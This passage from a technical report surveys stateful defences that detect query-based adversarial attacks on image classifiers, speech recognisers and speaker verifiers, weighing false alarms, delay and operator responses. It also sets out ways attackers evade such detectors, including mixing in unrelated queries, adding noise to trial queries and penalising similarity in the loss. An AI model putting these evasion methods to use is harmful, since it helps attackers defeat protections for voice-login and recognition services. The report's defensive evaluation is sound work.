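Wang and colleagues discuss false alarms but don't report a measured false alarm rate for AdvQDet. This makes its fast detection hard to evaluate, because a detector that flagged every query would detect attacks even sooner. More encouragingly, the encoder also detected an attack on image-captioning models within three queries, although Wang and colleagues had tuned it only on ImageNet photographs.

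Claims of complete protection also call for caution. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2026) examined recent stateful detectors that were claimed to be 100% robust, and found some weaknesses they shared and others specific to each system.

### From single matches to the shape of a run

A close match between two queries is weak evidence of an attack when harmless users also send near-duplicates. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore look at how groups of queries fit together. Their detector links each new query to the most similar earlier ones, gradually building a graph. An attack that estimates gradients leaves a regular pattern in the graph that harmless queries do not. It sends a cluster of noised copies of the working image, moves to a new working image, and then sends another cluster.

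A statistical filter first removes most harmless queries, and a neural network then examines the shape of what remains. The false alarm rate was 0.04%, even with noisy harmless traffic mixed in. FakeBob's rounds of 50 copies should produce the same pattern, though Li, Zhang and colleagues tested only images.

*Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) also looks for signs of an attack in how the queries change from one to the next, rather than in single matches.

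### Testing whether the scores are correlated over time

The method Lee and colleagues published in June 2026 first finds runs of similar queries, then applies the Ljung–Box test to their scores.

The first stage works much like Blacklight, but rounds the colour values more coarsely, in steps of 80, so that less similar images still count as a match. It also adds a secret offset to the values before rounding and occasionally rounds one up at random. Lee and colleagues added this randomness because they found that an attacker could evade Blacklight by changing a single pixel in each window.

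For CIFAR-10, the detector picks 45 windows of 20 values at random from each image and counts the image as similar to earlier ones if more than 33 windows match. For ImageNet, it picks 75 windows of 50 values and requires more than 7 matches. These settings are deliberately loose enough to let in some harmless queries, because the second stage can remove them.

Once a run contains at least 15 queries, the detector takes the class that the model predicted for the first one and lists the score of that class for every query in the run. The test computes

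$$Q=n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\hat\rho_k^{\,2}}{n-k},$$

where $n$ is the number of scores, $\hat\rho_k$ is the correlation between each score and the one $k$ queries later, and $h$ is the largest gap considered. A large $Q$ is unlikely if the scores are independent. The p-value is the probability of a $Q$ at least that large by chance, and the detector raises an alarm if it is below 0.025.

Suppose that the score falls by the same amount at each of 15 queries. Then $\hat\rho_1=0.8$, and with $h=1$,

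$$Q=15\cdot17\cdot\frac{0.8^2}{14}\approx11.7,$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.0006 and therefore an alarm. If the same 15 scores arrived in random order, $Q$ would typically be around 1, with a p-value of about 0.3. The test therefore responds to the order of the scores and not to their size. Because it squares the correlations, it also makes no difference whether the score is rising or falling.

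Lee and colleagues chose the threshold using only the Square Attack. At a threshold of 0.01, the test detected 52% of 15-query attack runs. At 0.025, it detected all of them and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless runs, close to the 2.5% expected by chance.

They then hid the first 50 queries of each attack among 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills. In their summary, they report a true positive rate, the share of attack queries detected, of up to 1.00, and a false positive rate of at most 0.06, on four attacks. The full results cover a fifth attack and are slightly less favourable. On CIFAR-10, the detector found every attack query with no false alarms. On ImageNet, 0.06 is the average false positive rate, and single attacks go up to 0.09:

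| Attack on ImageNet | Attacker sees | Blacklight: detected | Blacklight: false alarms | Lee and colleagues: detected | Lee and colleagues: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Label | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| HopSkipJump | Label | 0.98 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| HopSkipJump with frequency mixing | Label | 0.91 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Square | Scores | 0.94 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
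| SimBA | Scores | 0.87 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

The paper is inconsistent about what these rates mean. In one place it defines both as shares of the flagged queries, but then each pair would add up to 1, and the pairs don't. It more likely uses the usual definition, the share of harmless queries that the detector flags, so a rate of 0.06 would mean about 420 false alarms among the 7,000 harmless images. Lee and colleagues attribute the false alarms to ImageNet pictures with overlapping backgrounds.

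The method needs little computing power. Without a graphics card, it processed about 30,000 queries in one minute for CIFAR-10 and in two and a half minutes for ImageNet, or 2 to 5 milliseconds per query.

### Why the test suits attackers who use scores

An attacker who runs FakeBob has to raise the score to the threshold, however different they make the recordings sound. The test can track this increase even if the service hides its scores from customers. In the three label-only attacks in the table, the detector used scores that the attacker never saw.

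The trend also appears early. Lee and colleagues contrast their test with an older method, which flags accounts that send many images near the point where the classifier would change its answer. They argue that by then the attacker may be close to success and can finish on another account.

Lee and colleagues' tests don't show whether their detector would catch FakeBob. Both score-based attacks in the table use random search, so the score can move from one query to the next. But within a round of FakeBob, the working recording stays the same and the scores only fluctuate around one value. The harmless examples in the tests included 100 sequences, each made of noised copies of a single image, and the detector correctly flagged none of them. It might also fail to flag a single round of FakeBob.

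FakeBob's opposite pairs could still reveal the attack. If one copy raises the score slightly, its opposite lowers it by about the same amount. If the attacker sends the two copies in each pair consecutively, the scores have $\hat\rho_1\approx-0.5$. With 50 queries and $h=1$, $Q\approx13$ and the p-value is about 0.0003, so the test would raise an alarm in the first round.

The attacker can remove this pattern, with no drawback, by sending the copies in random order. The operator would then have to wait until the working recording changes and the average score moves. If each round raises the score by 0.002 and the copies' scores vary by only 0.0005 either way, the jump should be obvious early in the second round, after fewer than 100 queries. If the scores vary much more than that, the detector would need several rounds. Ten rounds would take 500 queries, which is still far fewer than FakeBob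 usually needs.

### What a speech version would need

Chen, Carlini and Wagner expect that any other kind of input would need its own similarity encoder, and Li, Shan and colleagues leave speech to future work. A speaker verifier already turns recordings into embeddings, but these would be poorly suited to a query history. The verifier is designed to give all recordings of one person similar embeddings, so a customer who logged in every morning would look like an attacker. The similarity encoder needs to place a recording close to its noised copies but far from recordings of the same person saying the same words on another day. A developer could train it on pairs of both kinds.

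Blacklight's method needs no encoder, but it would produce false matches in silence. Every sample in a pause is close to zero, so after coarse rounding the windows from any two recordings would be identical. Blacklight addresses a similar problem with handwritten digits on a black background by increasing the window from 20 values to 50. At 16,000 samples per second, 50 samples last about 3 milliseconds, far less than an ordinary pause, so a speech version would probably have to leave the pauses out. It would then ignore the parts of a recording where MEH-FEST finds the clearest traces of FakeBob's noise.

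The score test should transfer more easily to speaker verification, where each query already has a single score for the claimed speaker. Speech recognition has no fixed list of classes to follow, so the nearest equivalent is probably the transcript of the first query in the run. The operator could compute the probability the recogniser assigns to that transcript for each later query, and test whether it drifts.

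The operator would also need realistic harmless runs to set the thresholds. Lee and colleagues used camera stills, whose scores vary without a trend. Some harmless audio would be harder to tell from an attack. For example, a live-captioning app might resubmit a growing recording every second. Each query would contain almost all of the previous one, and the likelihood of the first transcript would fall steadily as more words arrived, so both stages of the test could flag the app.

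## Audio fingerprints as a memory of past queries

A stateful detector for speech can take its similarity measure from song-recognition services, which have matched noisy copies of recordings for more than twenty years. Guo, Sun and colleagues did this in 2023 with a detector that they describe as the first defence of speech recognition based on how adversarial audio is generated.

### Peaks, pairs and hashes

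An audio fingerprint is a compact summary of a recording that changes little when someone adds noise to the recording or compresses it. Wang, in *An Industrial-Strength Audio Search Algorithm*, describes the version behind Shazam, which had to identify a song from up to 15 seconds of noisy sound sent over a mobile phone. It has four steps:

1. Compute the spectrogram, which gives the strength of each frequency at each moment.
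2. Keep only the peaks, the points that are stronger than everything around them, and discard their strengths. This leaves a list of times and frequencies.
3. Pair each peak with several others in a zone near it.
4. Turn each pair into a hash, a single number that combines the two frequencies and the time between them.

AudioLabs' *Audio Identification*, a textbook page on the method, gives an exact definition of a peak. If $|X(n,k)|$ is the strength of frequency $k$ at time $n$, then $(n_0,k_0)$ is a peak if

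$$|X(n_0,k_0)|\ge|X(n,k)|\quad\text{whenever } |n-n_0|\le\tau \text{ and } |k-k_0|\le\kappa .$$

The numbers $\tau$ and $\kappa$ set the size of the neighbourhood, and a larger neighbourhood leaves fewer peaks.

Suppose a recording has one peak at 440 hertz after 1.20 seconds and another at 910 hertz after 1.35 seconds. Their hash combines the two frequencies and the 0.15 seconds between the peaks. Adding half a second of silence at the start moves the peaks to 1.70 and 1.85 seconds but doesn't change the hash. A pair is also much more distinctive than a single peak. With 10 bits for each of its three parts, a hash has about a billion possible values, whereas one frequency has 1,024.

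To compare two recordings, a program finds the hashes they share and subtracts each hash's time in one file from its time in the other. If the recordings match, most of these time differences are equal (half a second in the example). Hashes shared by chance give scattered differences. The score is the number of shared hashes that have the most common difference.

### Why a perturbed copy still matches

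A peak disappears only when one of its neighbours overtakes it. If the perturbation contributes at most $\eta$ to any point in the spectrogram, it can lower the peak by $\eta$ and raise a neighbour by $\eta$. The peak is therefore safe if

$$|X(n_0,k_0)|-|X(n,k)|>2\eta$$

for every neighbour. For example, if the peak has a strength of 1, its strongest neighbour 0.8, and $\eta$ is 0.03, the two can at worst move to 0.97 and 0.83, and the peak stays where it is.

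Some peaks have closer rivals and will be lost. If each peak survives with probability $p$, a particular pair survives with a probability of only about $p^2$. But each peak belongs to several pairs. With ten, the chance that a peak survives along with at least one of its partners is

$$p\,\big[1-(1-p)^{10}\big],$$

which is 0.4995 for $p=0.5$. Using pairs instead of single peaks therefore costs almost nothing in robustness.

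Wang mixed 250 song excerpts with noise from a busy pub and searched for them among 10,000 songs. The system identified half of the five-second excerpts when the noise had twice the power of the music, and half of the 15-second excerpts when the noise had about eight times the power. Adversarial perturbations are usually far quieter than the recording, so each version an attacker tries should easily match the one before it.

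According to Wang, the method can identify the right one among several performances of a song by the same artist, even when people can barely tell them apart. It should therefore not flag a customer who repeats a phrase at a voice login, though nobody appears to have tested it on repeated speech.

Fingerprints are least reliable during pauses, because silence has no strong peaks of its own and even a faint perturbation can decide where the peaks fall. The program can ignore peaks below a minimum strength, as AudioLabs does in its example code, but a recording with long pauses then has fewer peaks in its fingerprint.

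### A memory of 75 queries

Guo and colleagues use a simpler fingerprint than Wang's. Their detector finds the peaks in the same way, but combines each peak's frequency with its own time instead of pairing it with a second peak. The results form one long vector $x$. The detector does not count matching hashes. It compares the new vector with the vectors $y_1,\dots,y_{75}$ of the 75 queries in its memory and computes a weighted average of the similarities:

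$$s=\sum_{i=1}^{75}\alpha_i\,\frac{x\cdot y_i}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y_i\rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. The detector raises an alarm if $s$ exceeds a threshold $\delta$. New queries overwrite the old ones.

The weights are meant to reduce the effect of unrelated queries that an attacker might mix in. For each stored query, the detector takes the similarities of a few queries around it to the new query, divides their standard deviation by their mean, and subtracts the result from 1. If three neighbouring queries have similarities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.8, the mean is 0.57 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the weight is about 0.42 before scaling. If all three similarities were 0.8, or all three were 0.1, the weight would be 1, because the formula penalises sudden changes and not low values.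 An attacker who sent the unrelated queries in blocks might therefore avoid most of the penalty.

Guo and colleagues chose the threshold and the memory length the same way Chen, Carlini and Wagner did, again letting 0.1% of the harmless recordings raise an alarm. The threshold levelled off at a memory length of about 75, where it was 0.314 for one of their two collections and 0.207 for the other.

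The first collection is Mini-LibriSpeech, a small public set of speech recordings. Guo and colleagues made the second by cutting 100 songs into clips of three or four seconds and adding noise to some of them, which left 10,553 usable clips. The tests assume the operator knows whether an attacker is using speech or music and can apply the matching threshold. Guo and colleagues suggest that a service could tell speech from music by differences in rhythm and in how the energy varies.

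The false alarm rate of 0.1%, about 11 clips in the music collection, is therefore a setting rather than a test result. Guo and colleagues do not report how often the detector flagged harmless recordings that they had not used to set the threshold. They also streamed the clips in random order. With 100 songs, a memory of 75 clips would on average contain less than one other clip from the same song, so this harmless traffic has hardly any near-duplicates. They argue that ordinary users very rarely repeat a query, but the camera stills described by Lee and colleagues are a counterexample for image services.

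### Four attacks, one of which needs the operator

Guo and colleagues tested the detector on four attacks whose code was public. CommanderSong hides commands in music and targets Kaldi, an open-source recogniser. Devil's Whisper does the same against commercial services. The third attack, which they call IRTA, targets the recogniser Lingvo and places the perturbation where louder sounds keep people from hearing it. The fourth is Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech.

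| Attack | Recogniser | Original audio | Attacker's access | Queries per attack | Alarms per attack | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommanderSong | Kaldi | Music | White-box | about 300 | 3.92 | 98% |
| Devil's Whisper | Commercial services | Music | Answers and scores, plus a surrogate model | about 150 | 1.7 | 84.74% |
| IRTA | Lingvo | Speech | White-box | about 5,000 | 56 | 84% |
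| Carlini and Wagner | DeepSpeech | Speech | White-box | about 1,000 | 11 | 82.5% |

The detection rate is calculated over 75-query windows, not over whole attacks, so an attack that raised 11 alarms was still detected even though its rate is only 82.5%.

The paper's summary gives an average accuracy of over 90%, but the four rates in the table average 87.31%. The average is 91.37% for the two music attacks and 83.25% for the two speech attacks. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the pauses in speech, which leave fewer peaks to compare. The overall average passes 90% only in a second version of the detector, which adds noise to the audio.

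Only Devil's Whisper has gray-box access, the kind most relevant to this report. Guo and colleagues assume the operator could also observe each step of the three white-box attacks, although they say elsewhere that their defence does not cover an attacker who works on a local model.

The share of an attack completed before the first alarm depends mostly on the attack's length. Guo and colleagues give no average number of queries before the first alarm, but they say the detector could identify many attacks after 75 queries and needed almost 80 for Devil's Whisper. An alarm at query 75 comes 1.5% of the way through IRTA, 7.5% through Carlini and Wagner's attack and 25% through CommanderSong. An alarm at query 80 comes more than halfway through Devil's Whisper.

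At the first alarm during Carlini and Wagner's attack, the perturbation was only 13 decibels quieter than the speech. Carlini and Wagner's own final perturbations averaged 31 decibels quieter, so the attack was probably far from finished, although it may already have produced a perturbation that worked but was louder than the final one would be.

Very short recordings contain fewer peaks, but they seem to be of limited use to an attacker, at least with music. When Guo and colleagues shortened the clips, the attack produced the full command every time with clips longer than 3.19 seconds, but made more and more errors below that length.

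Their survey of other attacks lists several that need far more queries, from about 1,000 to about 150,000. They expected the detector to catch these too, but could not test the ones without public code. The survey covers only attacks on speech recognition, so it does not include FakeBob.

### Adding noise to the queries

Guo and colleagues then tested the detector against two attackers who know about it. The first adds random noise to every query to disturb the fingerprint. When the noise was 25 decibels below the recording, or about an eighteenth of its amplitude, the detection rate for the two music attacks did not change, and the rates for the two speech attacks rose to 94.5% and 97.5%.

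At 0 decibels, where the noise is as strong as the recording, the detection rate fell to 15% for IRTA and 22.5% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The music attacks were detected much more often, at 92.5% for CommanderSong and 75% for Devil's Whisper. But noise this loud also spoils the attack. The success rate of both music attacks fell to almost zero when the noise was louder than the recording.

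The published table has no level between 25 and 0 decibels, the range in which detection of the speech attacks drops from over 94% to under 23%. Guo and colleagues also object that a listener would notice such loud noise, but this applies only to the finished audio, because nobody listens to the trial versions. An attacker could evade detection by adding noise to the queries throughout the search and leaving it out of the final recording, provided that the recogniser's answers to the noisy queries are still useful for guiding the search.

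Since moderate noise helped, Guo and colleagues propose that the operator add it. With noise 75 decibels below the recording, which is practically inaudible, the average detection rate was 91.06%. With noise 50 and 25 decibels below, it was 93.69%. The figure above 90% comes from these results. All of the improvement comes from the two speech attacks, while the detection rate for Devil's Whisper stays at 84.74% throughout.

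Guo and colleagues attribute the higher detection rate to noise filling the pauses, which gives the fingerprint more to record. That may be right, but fresh noise in each query should put peaks in different places, making two copies less similar. If the operator adds the same noise to every recording, harmless recordings would also become more similar to one another. Guo and colleagues report no false alarm rate for this version, so the detection rate could be higher partly because the detector flags more recordings of every kind.

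### Mixing in unrelated queries

The second attacker sends unrelated recordings among the real queries. The table shows how the detection rate changes with the share of these fake queries in the memory:

| Attack | No fakes | 25% fakes | 40% fakes | 50% fakes | 60% fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommanderSong | 98% | 98% | 76.2% | 76.2% | 5.44% |
| Devil's Whisper | 84.74% | 79.66% | 57.2% | 33.47% | 0% |
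| IRTA | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 3% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 82.5% | 81.75% | 81% | 80.25% | 0% |

The detector works well when a quarter of the queries are fake, but it detects almost nothing when 60% are. Guo and colleagues still count robustness to fake queries among the paper's contributions, arguing that so many fakes would make the attack far more expensive.

Fake queries add a modest burden for the attacker. If 60% of the queries are fake, the attacker sends two and a half times as many in total. Devil's Whisper would need about 375 queries instead of 150. At up to 0.4 cents per query, the price implied by Liu, Yu and colleagues' estimate for Google's service, the 225 fakes would cost at most 90 cents. For IRTA, the total would rise from 5,000 to 12,500 queries, a larger burden but still well below the number some attacks on speech recognition already use.

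Averaging causes the sudden collapse. Suppose that attack queries have a similarity of 0.7 to one another and 0 to the fakes, that all weights are equal, and that the threshold is 0.314. With 50% fakes, the average is 0.35 and the detector raises an alarm. With 60% fakes, the average falls to 0.28, which is too low to trigger one.

The image detector of Chen, Carlini and Wagner averages over only the nearest stored queries, so it largely avoids this problem. If its history contained 100 attack queries and 150 fakes, the nearest 50 would all be attack queries. A speech detector could do the same by keeping a longer memory and using only the best matches.

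Wang's original hashes would suit such a memory. If a recording has 20 peaks per second and each peak forms ten pairs, a three-second query gives 600 hashes. Wang stores each hash, with its time and the track's identity, in 8 bytes, so the query takes up 4,800 bytes, compared with 96,000 for the audio itself. Because the hashes are in a sorted index, the program can look them up without comparing the new recording with every old one. Searching about 20,000 songs took 5 to 500 milliseconds on a PC of the time. Wang's system could also identify several songs playing at once, so an attacker who covered each query with a different sound might still be detected. No published speech detector appears to have used this kind of index.

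### Attacking the fingerprint directly

Random noise is a crude way to change a fingerprint. Guo and colleagues also tried shifting the waveform, changing the volume or pitch, and masking some frequencies, and found that these changes had no significant effect on the recogniser's output. They took this as a sign that such attacks would be difficult, but an attacker needs a change that alters the fingerprint while leaving the transcript alone. A small delay might do this, because this detector's fingerprint uses the time of each peak, whereas Wang's uses the time between two peaks. Guo and colleagues give no detection rates for these changes.

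Lee and colleagues describe the underlying problem for image detectors. The similarity measure the operator intends would take too long to compute, so the detector uses a faster approximation. An attacker can then look for queries that are close under the intended measure but far apart under the approximation. For audio fingerprints, the intended measure is roughly whether two recordings sound alike, and the approximation uses the positions of the peaks.

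Guo and colleagues at first expected that other adaptive attacks would probably have little impact. They later described one that could get past the detector, in which the attacker includes the fingerprint in the loss:

$$L'(x)=L(x)+\lambda\,s(x),$$

where $L$ is the usual loss, $s$ the similarity to the attacker's own earlier queries, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight to give to staying hidden. The attacker knows those earlier queries and can compute $s$ at home, so the extra term costs no queries. It does limit the attack. A quiet change can move only the peaks that have close rivals, so the attacker would have to make larger changes to the trial versions and still learn something from the answers. They did not run this attack, so it is unclear how much it would reduce the detection rate or how many more queries it would take.

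### The lack of later speech detectors

People who design attacks on speech recognition often assume that operators can notice repeated queries. Cheng and colleagues, for example, list better concealment as one benefit of sending fewer queries. But only Guo and colleagues appear to have published measurements of such detection on speech. No later speech detector seems to use a history of queries or to describe itself as early-stage or gray-box.

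Newer work on speech still examines one recording at a time, as in these two papers on finished audio. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) deals with attacks that reach a speaker verifier through a loudspeaker. In *MDD*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025) hide parts of a recording's spectrogram, add noise, and train a model to reconstruct the clean speech using the transcript.

The only direct evidence for detecting adversarial speech during generation is therefore one study of speech recognition, in which only one of the four attacks would really have sent queries to the operator. There is no direct evidence for speaker verification, though Guo and colleagues suggest extending their method to it with a suitable similarity measure. The existing fingerprint might already work, since it depends only on the sound, not on what the system does with it. During a FakeBob attack, a memory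 of 75 queries would hold one full round of 50 noised copies of the working recording and half of another round, and the recording would barely change between rounds. But the detector did worse on speech than on music because of the pauses, and FakeBob's noise also changes the sound most during pauses.

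## False alarms, delay and the response to an alarm

An operator wants a detector that catches every attack, raises no false alarms about ordinary users and detects an attack within a few queries. Improving one of these usually makes another worse. A stricter similarity threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses attackers who vary their queries more. Waiting for more evidence makes an alarm more reliable but delays it.

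Li, Shan and colleagues measured part of this trade-off on Blacklight, their image detector. Lowering its match threshold from 25 of the 50 fingerprint numbers to 15 raised the false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 from 0.0% to 0.74%, but the detector also caught more of the attacks that were allowed unusually large changes to the image. At three times the normal limit on changes, detection of the Boundary Attack rose from 75% to 100%, and detection of HopSkipJump from 55% to 70%. At four times the limit, detection of the Boundary Attack rose from 40% to 95%, but detection of HopSkipJump stayed at 40%. Each figure comes from only 20 attacks, but a looser threshold evidently helps much more against some attacks than others.

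### An upper limit on the detection rate

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives a limit on how well any detector of this kind can perform. The detector uses a feature extractor $H$ to turn each input into a list of numbers, called its features, and flags a query if its features are within a distance $\tau$ of those of an earlier query. The attacker adds random noise with standard deviation $\beta$ to every value in a natural input, much as FakeBob does to make its noised copies.

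The main assumption is that $H$ roughly preserves distances. For any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$,

$$K_L\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert\le\lVert H(x_1)-H(x_2)\rVert\le K_U\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert ,$$

where $K_L$ and $K_U$ are the least and the most that $H$ can stretch a distance. If $\alpha^{fp}$ is the chance that the detector matches two unrelated natural inputs, then the chance $\alpha^{det}$ that it matches a noised copy to its original satisfies

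$$\alpha^{det}\le\frac{1}{\Gamma(d/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac d2,\frac{r^2}{2}\right),\qquad r=\frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{\beta}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha^{fp}} .$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in an input, $M$ is the average distance between two natural inputs, and $\Gamma$ and $\gamma$ are the complete and lower incomplete gamma functions. The right-hand side is the probability that the attacker's noise vector has length at most $r\beta$.

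The proof has two steps. First, the detector can match a noised copy only if the noise is no longer than $\tau/K_L$. Second, a low false alarm rate means that $\tau$ can't be much larger than the typical distance between unrelated inputs, or the detector would match those too. Avoiding false alarms therefore limits how much noise the detector can tolerate. The limit on detection falls when the attacker adds more noise or when natural inputs are more alike. It rises with $K_U/K_L$, because an extractor that stretches some distances more than others has room to separate unrelated inputs while keeping versions of the same input together. A high ratio doesn't guarantee that the extractor stretches the right distances.

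The formula is more useful for showing these directions than for predicting a detection rate. Reducing $\alpha^{fp}$ from 1% to zero changes $r$ by only 1%. The limit also stays very close to 100% until the noise is about as large as the distance between two unrelated inputs. Two unrelated speech recordings of equal loudness differ by about 1.4 times the amplitude of either one, so the attacker's noise would have to be louder than the speech before the formula ruled anything out, and FakeBob's noise is far fainter than that.

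The experiments are more informative about practical detectors. Hooda and colleagues tested the feature extractors of Blacklight and PIHA, another image detector. PIHA's extractor blurs an image, keeps only its hue and summarises the pattern of neighbouring blocks. They measured false matches on a million images each from TinyImages and ImageNet, but for PIHA on ImageNet they used 100,000 images and extrapolated. To measure detection, they added noise to 100 images. At every noise level, catching more noised copies meant accepting more false matches, and stronger noise worsened this trade-off. Both extractors performed poorly on ImageNet once $\beta$ exceeded 0.01.

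They also estimated how unevenly each extractor stretches distances, using 10,000 pairs of original and noised images. PIHA had the wider spread and the better detection rates, as the theory predicts. The comparison covers only two extractors, and neither is continuous, so neither satisfies the theorem's assumption.

Louder noise also makes the attacker's gradient estimates less useful. When Hooda and colleagues followed gradients estimated with larger $\beta$, the classifier's loss increased less. This is plausible, since widely spaced copies measure the average slope over a large region instead of the slope at the current input. The theorem they offer in support is wrong as stated, though the measurements don't depend on it. The theorem implies that the length of the estimate becomes almost certainly right as $\beta$ approaches zero, whereas in their formula the estimate shrinks to zero.

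### How much to remember

Hooda and colleagues define a false alarm as a match between one pair of natural inputs, but a detector compares each query with everything in its memory. If a pair matches by chance with probability $p$ and the memory holds $n$ queries, the chance of at least one false match is

$$1-(1-p)^n ,$$

assuming that the matches are independent. With $p$ at one in a million, a memory of 75 queries gives a false alarm rate of 0.0075%. A memory of a million gives 63%. An operator who extends the memory therefore has to tighten the threshold or require more than one match.

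Clearing a detector's memory more often lets a patient attacker finish sooner. Li, Shan and colleagues simulated an attacker who stops whenever Blacklight rejects a query and resumes after Blacklight has cleared its memory. The fastest of five attacks on CIFAR-10 needed an average of 1,092 clearings, which would take about three years if the operator cleared the memory once a day, or about 45 days if the operator cleared it every hour.

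The speech detector used by Guo, Sun and colleagues stores 75 queries, which is too few for customers to share one memory. A service with a million queries a day receives 75 in about six and a half seconds. PhantomSound sends roughly one query a second, so the memory would hold six or seven of its queries and nearly 70 from other people. The detector caught almost no attacks once 60% of the memory was unrelated audio. Each account would therefore need a separate memory, and an attacker could then divide the queries between accounts.

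### Why harmless speech repeats itself

No study appears to have measured how often ordinary speech queries nearly duplicate one another, but there are good reasons to expect that some do. Users may resend files or repeat phrases. A company that transcribes its phone calls may submit the same recorded greeting thousands of times a day, and many people may play the same song or broadcast near a microphone.

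A broadcast containing the word "Alexa" can wake Amazon's devices in thousands of homes at once. According to VentureBeat's *Why Alexa usually won't respond when someone says 'Alexa' on TV*, Amazon's servers compare each request with fingerprints of known broadcasts and with a fraction of the other requests arriving at about the same time. If the audio matches requests from at least two other customers, Amazon treats it as a likely "media event". Amazon estimated that fingerprints made on the spot can stop 80 to 90 percent of devices from responding to an unexpected broadcast, according to Fortune (2018). For planned advertisements, Amazon asks companies on its *Audio Fingerprinting* page to send the final audio at least 12 business days in advance.

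This shows that matching audio from different customers is common enough for Amazon to have built a system to handle it, but the evidence doesn't give a false alarm rate for an attack detector. An attack detector could use a similar list of known broadcasts to avoid false alarms.

Amazon's other rule, which treats matches between several customers as a sign of a broadcast, would be risky for this purpose because an attacker who spreads queries across several accounts would produce the same matches. A closer comparison of the waveforms might distinguish a broadcast from an attack. Recordings of one advertisement in different living rooms contain different echoes and background noise, while FakeBob's copies are almost identical sample by sample. Audio fingerprints are poorly suited to this check because they are designed to be insensitive to differences in echo and noise.

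### A thousand false alarms and ten attacks

Suppose a speech service receives one million harmless queries a day and its detector flags 0.1% of them, the rate that Guo and colleagues used to set their threshold. The service then gets 1,000 false alarms a day. If the detector also raises one alarm for each of ten attackers that day, only 10 of the 1,010 alarms, or about 1%, are real. If each alarm takes two minutes to check by hand, checking them all would take nearly 34 hours of work a day.

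The operator could instead wait until an account has several flagged queries. Suppose that the million queries come from 50,000 customers who send 20 each, that false alarms strike at random, and that all ten attackers send enough similar queries to meet the requirement:

| Flagged queries required per account | Harmless accounts flagged per day | Share of flagged accounts that are attackers |
|---|---|---|
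| 1 | 990 | 1% |
| 2 | 9.4 | 52% |
| 3 | 0.06 | 99% |

With three required, the service would wrongly flag a customer about once every 18 days.

Real false alarms are unlikely to be random. A customer whose app resends every recording will set off the detector repeatedly. If five customers had such apps, the operator would still flag five harmless accounts every day, a third of all flagged accounts, whatever reasonable number of matches it required. Requiring more matches removes isolated coincidences, but clearing these repetitive customers takes other evidence, such as the score test of Lee and colleagues.

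The delay from waiting for three alarms depends on the detector. Blacklight flags nearly every query in most attacks, so waiting for three matches would usually delay the response by only a few queries. The speech detector normally checks once every 75 queries, so three alarms would take about 225 queries, while the Devil's Whisper attack finishes after about 150.

### Choosing a response

How many false alarms an operator can accept depends on what it does to the people it flags. If the operator only rejects the query, the thousand customers in the example have to repeat themselves, as users of voice systems already do. If it suspends accounts, it locks out 990 customers a day.

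Li, Shan and colleagues chose to reject queries partly for this reason, but rejection lets the attacker learn which queries the detector flagged. Guo and colleagues suggest blacklisting the user or sending a warning. A warning does little harm to an innocent customer, but it also reveals the detector.

The operator could also return misleading answers, so that the attacker continues in the wrong direction. Li, Shan and colleagues noted that the operator would then have to do more computation, keep track of what it has told each attacker, and avoid accidentally giving a correct answer to a real attack. In speech recognition, a wrongly flagged customer would also receive a false transcript without knowing it was false. That seems worse than an open refusal, particularly if the customer is dictating a medical note.

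Returning coarser scores is a much milder response, because most customers would not notice. Lee and colleagues note that a defender can also add noise to the scores. Neither change helps much against PhantomSound and other attacks that never use scores, so a service that already hides its scores needs a different response.

An operator could also apply these responses in stages, coarsening the scores after one match, rejecting queries after three, and suspending the account only after a person has looked at the log. The early steps would do very little harm to innocent customers, so the operator could set a looser threshold and get the first alarm earlier.

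### Adding noise before the system listens

An operator can also disrupt FakeBob's search by adding faint noise to incoming recordings, which makes the small score differences the search relies on unreliable. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a GMM verifier. The test consisted of 20 attacks against each of two enrolled speakers, with at most 1,000 rounds per attack.

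The table gives the average for the two speakers. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the verifier wrongly rejects genuine speakers as often as it wrongly accepts impostors.

| Standard deviation of added noise | FakeBob's success | Average rounds | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 23 | 1.05% |
| 0.001 | 24.4% | 93 | 1.21% |
| 0.002 | 5.2% | 605 | 1.92% |
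| 0.005 | 4.1% | 695 | 3.94% |

The middle setting of 0.002, which equals FakeBob's cap on the perturbation, looks like the best compromise. At that setting, attacks also took about 25 times as long. More noise doubled the error rate again but hardly reduced the attack's success any further. On an i-vector verifier, tested with one speaker, noise at 0.002 reduced the attack's success from 100% to 1.0% and raised the equal error rate from zero to 0.78%. Removing noise from the recordings worked less well. On the GMM verifier, FakeBob still succeeded 56% of the time, and the attack didn't take much longer.

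The 5.2% understates the danger to a voice login, because an attacker needs to pass only once. Chang and colleagues played each finished recording to the verifier 100 times, with new noise each time, and averaged the results. But FakeBob stops as soon as a single trial passes the threshold. If their average of 605 rounds counts failed attacks as 1,000 rounds, at least 40% of the attacks must have ended with a passing trial, though most of those recordings would have failed on later attempts.

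Chang and colleagues also tested only the standard attack. An attacker who knew about the noise could send each copy several times and average the scores, or keep raising the score well past the threshold so that the finished recording passes more reliably. Both would require more queries. Even for the standard attack, at FakeBob's usual 50 queries a round, the noise raises the average number of queries from about 1,150 to about 30,000. A stateful detector therefore has many more queries to examine, provided that it receives the audio before the operator adds the noise.

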